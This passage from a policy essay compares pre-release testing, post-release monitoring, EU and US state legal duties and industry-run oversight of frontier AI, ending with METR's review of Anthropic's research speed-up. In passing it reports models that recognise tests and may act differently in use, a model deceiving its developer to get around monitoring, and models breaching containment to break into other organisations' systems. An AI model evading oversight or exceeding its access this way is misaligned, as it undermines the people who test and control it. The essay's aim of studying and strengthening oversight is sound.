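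Three thousand failures a day is probably tolerable if the model is only being rude, but even one failure is too many if it writes a working attack on a water utility. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million clean runs, equal to three days of the model's normal use. Use after release therefore tests for rare faults on a larger scale than any review could.

Pre-release review looks better under the formula when faults are common. Kaur shows that if a model fails 1% of the time, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to keep the chance of passing it by mistake below 5%. Review can therefore be an efficient way to catch a model that often does something dangerous, and there is no good reason to leave such a fault for customers to discover.

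These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the test runs are independent. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that handles one version well will tend to handle others from the same template well too. Kaur gives the example of a test with 25 prompts from each template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results. Such a test provides only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. With that rough correction, the 10,000 clean runs would be equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 10,000 failures a day.

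The second assumption is that the test resembles real use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of safety prompts with 9,089 questions people had asked chatbots. On a standard measure of textual similarity, prompts within the test sets scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real questions. Tests of deliberate misuse should look different from ordinary chat, so the gap doesn't show that they are bad tests of what attackers do. But a clean result doesn't show how the model handles requests unlike those in the test, unless there is some reason to think it treats both kinds alike. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns of the same problem with statistical guarantees for AI agents, which hold only under assumptions that auditors do not test.

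Developers' published results are often harder to interpret than this example. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a failure rate of 0%, reported without the number of runs, might be rounded, so it doesn't establish that testers saw no failures. Government testers could make such results easier to interpret, with little effort, by insisting on the number of runs.

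An attempt by skilled people can also provide much more evidence than a prompt from a fixed list. Kaur imagines a team that would break a dangerous model nine times out of ten and an acceptable one only once in ten. If this team tries and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark designed to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. This is probably the best statistical argument for concentrating scarce experts on a few models. It requires the team to know its success rate, which it can measure by attacking a model known to be dangerous. Developers routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

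### What changes after release

The main objection to relying on pre-release review is that the product keeps changing after release. A new tool can introduce weaknesses, like the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, that a test of the model alone would miss. Participants in the 2025 US workshops complained that vendors released new features so quickly that customers struggled to set up monitoring for each one before it went live.

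Customers also change models. When a company fine-tunes a model on its own data, the model may stop refusing requests it used to refuse. One workshop participant told the US centre that people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations do not monitor for this. Developers also do not fully control who uses their models. A model that office workers use to draft emails poses different risks when children or doctors start to rely on it, even if the model itself has not changed.

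The Fable 5 episode is the clearest recent example of testers failing to anticipate what users would try. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch. By the third day after release, officials had the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The US centre tested both the old and new safeguards. Reviewers in May could not have assessed the product that customers received in July, because Anthropic had not yet built the filter. But testers had found no universal jailbreak before launch, and none had been found by the end of June, so the early review held up on the most serious question.

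Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Rao and colleagues cite research that found this, and note the suspicion that such models may behave differently once customers use them. More testing is a poor remedy, because further runs will reveal little new if a model adopts the same cautious strategy whenever it detects a test. Monitoring after release avoids part of the problem because it observes the model doing real work, though a model might also learn to recognise the monitoring.

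### What NIST found about monitoring

Most of this evidence comes from *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Staff at the US testing centre started with 23 papers and followed references and recommendations until they had 87. In April and May 2025 they also held three online workshops, one with 33 federal officials, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. Those numbers add up to 216, although the publication gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and staff did the same with extracts from the papers.

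Rao and colleagues arrived at six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties:

| Category | What it checks | Main gaps and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable sets of correct answers; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent | Records lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether people understand the system and get good results | Little knowledge of who uses it, what they want or how it changes their behaviour |
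| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service; complicated rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | No settled measures of benefit; incident records miss widespread harm; effects of open-weight models are hard to trace |

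Human factors had the longest list of difficulties, and accounted for a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the extracts from the literature. Practitioners seem to worry about human factors more than researchers write about them. Participants also described problems that affected every category: a shortage of trusted standards, poor information sharing between companies, high costs, too few qualified staff and a lack of incentives to report incidents.

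The review is useful evidence about what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring discovers a danger that testing missed. The dispute depends on that frequency, which researchers have measured much more carefully for medicines. The review also includes only papers published by June 2025, so it describes problems with models that are now well out of date.

NIST calls monitoring necessary because controlled tests leave a great deal unknown, but its findings also show that monitoring is immature. If officials moved their best testers from review to monitoring today, those testers would leave a task with known methods for one where participants could not agree on what to measure.

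### Reviewing each new version

Supporters of review can answer much of the objection by repeating the review for each update. If a developer adds a browser, retrains the model or replaces its filters, officials can test the new version before its release. They would keep the advantages of a fixed date and a responsible agency, and would catch any common fault that the update introduced. Anthropic has already promised to give US officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It has also promised to share new safeguards for testing when it finds a serious bypass.

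The workload would grow quickly. A developer that released a major version every two months, and gave officials the full 30 days each time, would have a model under review about half the time. With six such developers, officials would have an average of three reviews under way on any day. They could shorten the reviews, but then they would make fewer runs and could rule out less.

They would also need to decide what counts as a major version. Rao and colleagues found no agreement on what should trigger a new evaluation, and a developer in a hurry would have good reason to call its changes minor. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that an update has halved a 1% failure rate. The largest of the eight test suites she examined has 2,100. Testers can count the old version's runs without failures towards the 3/n bound for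 the new one only if the update has not changed the relevant behaviour, which is what they are trying to find out.

Officials would miss some dangers no matter how often they repeated the review. Customers fine-tune models and connect them to new tools without a new release from the developer. Rare failures would go undetected each time, and a model that recognises tests could recognise all of them. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be visible in any single conversation, let alone in a laboratory. A review before each launch might also miss incidents that occurred during earlier training and testing.

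Officials also need a reason to retest a model that its developer hasn't changed. They retested Fable 5 in June because Amazon's researchers had found a bypass and the government heard about it. If the researchers had kept quiet, the next review might have been months away. A government that relied on repeated review would still need someone to receive such reports between versions, judge which were serious and call the testers back.

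## The case for legal duties and a regulator with continuing powers

A law can name the official who receives reports about a released model and require the developer to keep reporting even when it would rather stop. Supporters of legal duties argue that no voluntary agreement can guarantee continued reporting. A developer has most reason to leave an agreement when monitoring finds a problem that is embarrassing or expensive to fix, which is also when the public most needs it to stay.

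A duty to report does little by itself. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model entered a hospital's computer system during a test, and describes the episode as minor. The regulator needs the test logs to judge whether that is true, and the company may not want to hand them over. If the logs reveal a serious fault, someone must be able to order a repair, or take the model off the market until the company fixes it. The company must also expect a penalty for refusing that is larger than the cost of the repair. Drug regulators already hold similar powers over medicines on sale.

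Two laws with nearly identical duties can differ greatly in force because of the size of their penalties. If regulators discover one hidden failure in ten and the maximum fine is $1 million, a company that hides a failure faces an expected fine of at most $100,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. A maximum of $1 billion raises that figure to $100 million. Few companies are quite so calculating, and a scandal would harm them in other ways, but the larger fine is still a much stronger deterrent.

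### What EU law requires

The European Union has the most developed system of this kind. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks.

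Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties continue after release.

The Act leaves most of the practical detail to the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter appeared as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer that signs the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The report describes the model, its risks and its safeguards. The developer runs lighter checks between full assessments, collects evidence from real use, and revises the report when something important changes. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update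 at least every six months. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before launch, so the EU system is much closer to continuing supervision than to licensing.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. They run from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement, or has reasonable grounds to suspect it:

- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
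- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the escape or theft of a model's weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. Signatories must also search news coverage, research papers and incident databases for harm they don't know about, and give users a clear way to report it. These requirements are demanding, but they concern serious harm, so they don't cover many near misses.

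To reassure companies that fear incriminating themselves, the Commission has taken the view that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice. The Commission's position also falls short of a safe harbour, because it does not promise a smaller fine to companies that report promptly.

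### The AI Office's powers

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes the year between as a grace period in which companies could work with the office to meet the standards. For models that were on sale before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

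According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, require a developer to correct faults or reduce risks, and impose fines. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe as much as €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer to a request for information, which gives companies some incentive to report accurately.

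The office used its mildest power first, sending developers of general-purpose models a "simple request for information" on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found supervision "very cooperative" until then. He read the requests as a sign that the office now expected companies to have their documents in order.

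The EU AI Office then requested information about particular failures. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had already volunteered documents about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, but that the office judged the documents insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies also had to say in how many other cases a model had breached containment, whether the breaches affected the EU and what they had changed as a result.

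This sequence helps show why supporters want compulsory powers. A partner who receives too little detail in a voluntary account can only ask again, whereas the AI Office can back a second request with the threat of a fine. The sequence is weaker evidence that the powers work, because a request is only the first step. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three advocacy groups urged EU leaders in November to be ready to use the other powers, including fines and removal from the market.

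The episode also exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of that question. If the narrower reading prevails, the duties would not cover some of the failures that most worry the Act's supporters.

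### The Code's taskforce as a standing group

A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that leaves still has every legal duty under the Act. It must prove compliance some other way, and will probably face more questions from the AI Office. Meta has never signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both are subject to the same fines as other developers.

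The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which works within this compulsory framework. Signatories choose whether to join. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and much smaller European firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA. Independent scientists, campaigners and national regulators have no seats, though the taskforce may consult outsiders.

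At the meetings, companies and officials compare ways of applying the Code, discuss new research and comment on draft guidance. The AI Office tells members what it will expect of them. BABL AI reports that the taskforce must meet once a year and that the office can call extra meetings on its own initiative or when members ask. The taskforce had met four times by 17 July 2026. The office publishes a list of participants and short summaries of the meetings, but withholds commercial secrets.

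At the July meeting, officials could address competing developers together, so each company knew what the others had heard. Separate inspections can't do this. Some developers' safety policies contain "marginal-risk clauses", under which a company might change its safety approach because a competitor has released a capable but possibly unsafe model. If every company has such a clause, one careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry. The AI Office told the signatories at the meeting to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards, according to the CADE Project.

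The taskforce's published tasks do not include pooling incident reports, which each company sends separately to the AI Office. A developer may therefore learn little about a rival's near miss unless officials pass on what they learn.

Other bodies provide some of the independence the taskforce lacks. In June 2026, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and it contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, the AI Board, which represents the member states, reviewed recent incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

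### California, New York and Illinois

The US Congress has passed no comparable law, so the states have moved first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are both modest laws of this kind. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

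| Law | Who it covers | What developers report, and how soon | Outside audits | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heavier duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | None required | January 2026 |
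| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None required | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties broadly similar to those in California and New York | Every year, starting in 2028 | Start of 2027 |

The fines are small by European standards. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, whereas the AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. These laws probably depend more on publicity and the risk that a breach would look bad in a later lawsuit than on the fines.

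New York's short deadline also achieves less than it appears to, because companies only have to report what the law defines as an incident, and state definitions can be narrow. In California, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not qualify. The EU's Code explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

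California's best contribution is its duty to report on internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The summary is due every three months unless the company and the office agree on another reasonable schedule.

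California's reporting duty covers models that are not yet near release, which pre-release review and much of EU law can miss. If a company's staff concluded in February that a model could disable the company's security, the state's emergency officials should receive a summary of that finding by the spring. But the summary is based on the company's own assessment, and the duty gives officials no right to test the model.

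State laws also have an uncertain future. CSIS notes that the federal government wants a national framework that would override differing state rules. Although companies can't withdraw from a legal duty, they can lobby Congress to remove it.

### Reporting on AI that builds AI

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The concern is a feedback loop in which a model that speeds up research helps produce a better model, which speeds up research again. A regulator that watches only released products would learn about the acceleration late, perhaps after the company's own staff could no longer follow the work in detail.

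Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had described how such disclosure could work in a broader blueprint that August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Developers would file a confidential statement every quarter, and another whenever something material changed. Suppose a company reports in April that its models write most of the code for experiments while people choose which experiments to run. If it lets the models choose in May, it would have to tell the government without waiting for the July filing. Officials would publish only a yearly summary covering the whole industry. If a filing worried them, they could send in accredited private examiners.

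IFP, a Washington think tank, makes a similar proposal but puts more weight on openness. It wants companies to publish information about trends and risks in automated research, and wants Congress to require them to disclose how they manage those risks. Publishing this information would let outside researchers catch misleading claims, but it would also show competitors how a company organises its most valuable work, so companies would probably disclose more in confidential filings.

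Under either version, companies could measure automation by lines of code, hours saved or experiments run without supervision, and each measure would give a different picture of how far it has gone. Officials would have to prescribe the measures, or nobody could compare the filings. Even so, this information looks like one of the more useful things a regulator could ask for, since outsiders have almost no other way to get it.

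### China's filing system

China's duties apply mainly to AI services offered to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. If the service later produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Officials can also require the company to explain its training data and algorithm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. But the Chinese measures exempt research not offered to the public, so they leave out the internal use that California covers. They also serve political censorship, not only safety, so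 they are a poor guide to how well mandatory reporting controls the dangers that worry other governments. The rules may soon widen, as China's economic planning agency promised in November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

### Ageing rules and empty reports

Critics of legislation point out that a statute describes the technology that existed when legislators wrote it. A threshold of 10^25 operations may soon cover dozens of unremarkable models, or miss a dangerous one that a company trained with less compute. The doubt over models that escape during testing may be another example, since legislators had mainly products in mind when they wrote the Act.

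Supporters reply that the law should fix the duties and leave the detail to documents that officials can revise. The European Commission reviews the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) at least every two years, and can issue guidance in the meantime. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), for example, interprets the Code's requirement that companies decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. It distinguishes the people who own a risk from those who monitor it, those who check the controls and those who oversee the whole effort, and gives companies a checklist. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) suggests applying the rules to developers rather than to individual models, because a system's abilities now depend on the model, the software around it and the computing power it uses.

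ARI's suggestion seems right, and would avoid many arguments about which version of a product counts. The flexible documents are a weaker answer because they also go out of date, though more slowly than statutes. Two years is a long time in AI, and the guidance on responsibility came out 15 months after the Code it explains.

A second worry is that reporting turns into paperwork, as lawyers learn which phrases satisfy the regulator and reports grow longer and less informative. The CSIS finding gives this some support, because a law that mirrors what companies already do may only require them to post documents they would have written anyway. According to Uuk, the groups that wrote to EU leaders in November make the related complaint that the most demanding EU duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that officials can't yet verify claims about things such as computing power and test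 results.

Officials need sources of information that the company doesn't control. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, a complaint tool for the public, and another channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. If a developer reports no serious incidents but three of its customers describe the same incident, officials know which documents to demand. The power to test a model also gives officials independent information, and Illinois's audits might too. Developers may or may not report early and fully, but a regulator that never checks will receive many reports with little useful information.

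### Small offices and lost business

The AI Office oversees some of the richest companies in the world, but it has few people to do the checking. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office had 145 staff in all, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance.

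How serious this is depends on what the staff are trying to do. If ten developers each had three leading models and sent two reports a year on every model, the office would receive 60 reports a year. That is fewer than two for each member of the safety team, so the office could read them all. Verifying them would be much harder, because specialists may need weeks of testing and expensive computing time to check a claim that a model can't help to build a weapon.

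Supporters therefore want the EU AI Office to set priorities. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, told Soares that it should focus on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. That may not be enough; a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Resources are also short in the United States, where IFP proposes giving the federal testing centre at least $84 million a year. These sums are small compared with what the companies spend, so the shortage seems to be more a political choice than a limit on what regulation can do.

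Politicians give most weight to the objection that strict rules drive away business. A developer might launch later in Europe or leave out features there, and European start-ups might struggle with duties that a large American company can give to its legal department. The US government opposes international AI rules because, it argues, they slow innovation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports Virkkunen's answer that good regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. ARI's president, Brad Carson, makes a similar point in a release by Rocco, comparing AI developers with carmakers, banks and drug companies, which all work under clear federal rules.

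Neither side has much evidence specific to frontier models, since enforcement is only four months old. The design of the laws addresses part of the worry. The EU's duties apply to any company that sells in its market, wherever it is based, so they don't single out European firms. The American revenue thresholds spare start-ups from the heavier duties, and the EU's systemic-risk duties apply only to developers of the most advanced models. The EU has also postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, until December 2027, while keeping the duties on frontier models in force.

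The fear of lost business may do more damage by making officials reluctant to use their powers. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". An official considering the first large fine against an American AI developer will know it could start a trade dispute. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement "to set the tone for years", and the sixth month ends in early February 2027.

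## The case for an industry-run safety body and outside auditors

Supporters of industry-run oversight doubt that any government will recruit enough specialists to supervise AI developers, and propose that the developers pay for the specialists instead. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. At that salary, the $84 million a year that IFP wants for the US testing centre would hire 84 engineers and leave nothing for computing power. Congress doesn't authorize civil service salaries of $1 million, but an industry-funded private body could pay that much.

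Developers also have a selfish reason to police one another, because one company's accident can lead to restrictions on all of them. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, according to Thomas. American nuclear operators set up their own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident for much the same reason. The shared interest has limits, since a developer also gains customers when a rival is offline for three weeks. It is probably strongest for accidents bad enough to turn the public against AI in general.

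The third argument is speed. People who train models every day are likely to notice first when a test has stopped working, and within weeks they could rewrite the rule that requires it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes this case, observing that frontier AI moves "on a different clock" from federal rulemaking.

### How FINRA governs stockbrokers

The usual model for an industry-run safety body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA licenses people who sell securities, monitors each day's trading for manipulation and resolves disputes.

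Brokers have to join FINRA. If one cheats its clients, FINRA's inspectors can go through its records, and FINRA can fine or expel it. Expulsion is a severe penalty because a broker can't keep operating without membership.

A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. FINRA's rules have the force of law, but the SEC must approve them and can add to them or delete parts. A broker that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member. Thomas notes that Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

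FINRA has thousands of members, so it can expel one without much loss. An AI body might start with six members, and all of them would know that expelling Google would mean losing a large part of the body's income and expertise.

### Proposals for an AI version

Thomas proposed an AI body of this kind in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version, in which a board of independent technical experts would review models before release. The industry would fund the body, whose staff would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for cyber and biological threats, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

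Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body under the SEC. Fortune points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulatory organisations. But the SEC's staff can't judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so Thomas would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's testing centre.

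OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three plan to start without government oversight, so their body would have no counterpart to the SEC, whose role gives FINRA's rules their legal force.

Vinh Nguyen addressed that gap in his advice to the Super Intelligence Force, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on 7 October. The Force's chairman, Jay Clayton, oversaw FINRA when he ran the SEC, and Nguyen expected him to give the accord's six signatories an implicit go-ahead. Nguyen warned that nobody would trust the six if they alone defined safety. He thought they would probably measure a few things, such as hacking ability and how well people can control a model, and neglect others, such as leaks of personal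 information.

His remedy is to widen the membership so that banks and hospitals that use the models, government laboratories and public-interest groups advise on standards. If the companies ignored these advisers, the advisers could object in public or go to an official the Force had chosen as overseer. A national laboratory such as Sandia would help decide what to measure. The Force and the new body would also agree on how companies notify officials of major incidents. This last proposal would add some of the information exchange that a standing group provides and a body that only wrote standards would not.

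### RAND's four models

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to make developers protect their models from theft, misuse and tampering. They examined seven American compliance schemes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. Their ratings of the four approaches are judgements.

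| Model | Who leads | Where the government stands | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Sets the rules, inspects, and can penalise or suspend a developer | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | A federal purchasing programme | Acts as a customer that buys only from authorised developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
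| Industry-led certification | An industry consortium | Has no enforcement role; the consortium certifies members and can decertify them | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | Each company | Helps with standards, intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

Industry-led certification scores poorly because companies can decline to take part, so the consortium has to keep its rules mild enough to attract them. Mitch and colleagues also see advantages in it, since companies may follow rules more sincerely if they wrote them, and the rules are more likely to suit the way developers work.

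The White House accord is closest to self-regulation with collaboration, and the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is closest to industry-led certification. A copy of FINRA would fit neither description, because companies would have to join and a government agency could overrule them. So the low ratings are a reasonable criticism of the companies' current plan, but a much weaker one of Thomas's.

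### What companies share with one another

Part of an industry body already exists in the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not members.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement the members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak that might work on several companies' models; threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break in; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons. If Anthropic finds that a trick defeats its filters, OpenAI can test its own filters against the same trick the next day.

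The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and have used them to improve their safeguards. That is encouraging, but it is the Forum's own account. The full agreement is not public, as the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The agreement covers sharing among companies. Any briefing of officials is voluntary and may be informal, according to the Forum's 2026 paper on incident reporting.

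### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company can also let outsiders examine its records. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

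METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews. They also saw test scores for internal models, figures for the computing power used in training, and forecasts of a future model's performance, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Most regulators have never seen comparable information from inside a developer.

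In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

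The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. These figures are good evidence that progress has sped up, but readers with only the published evidence can't be confident that its pace has doubled.

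METR could not publish all of its evidence because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

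Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be very useful to its competitors. But that doesn't justify withholding the full version from officials with security clearances. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should read the full version and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

METR also compared what Anthropic wrote on the same subject in the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and found that the public wording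 understated the acceleration.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

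This result strongly supports outside assessment. Each word of the public sentence was defensible, and only someone who had read the private version could tell that the sentence was misleading. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and the other five signatories of the accord have no duty to allow anything comparable.

### Who pays the auditor, and what it checks

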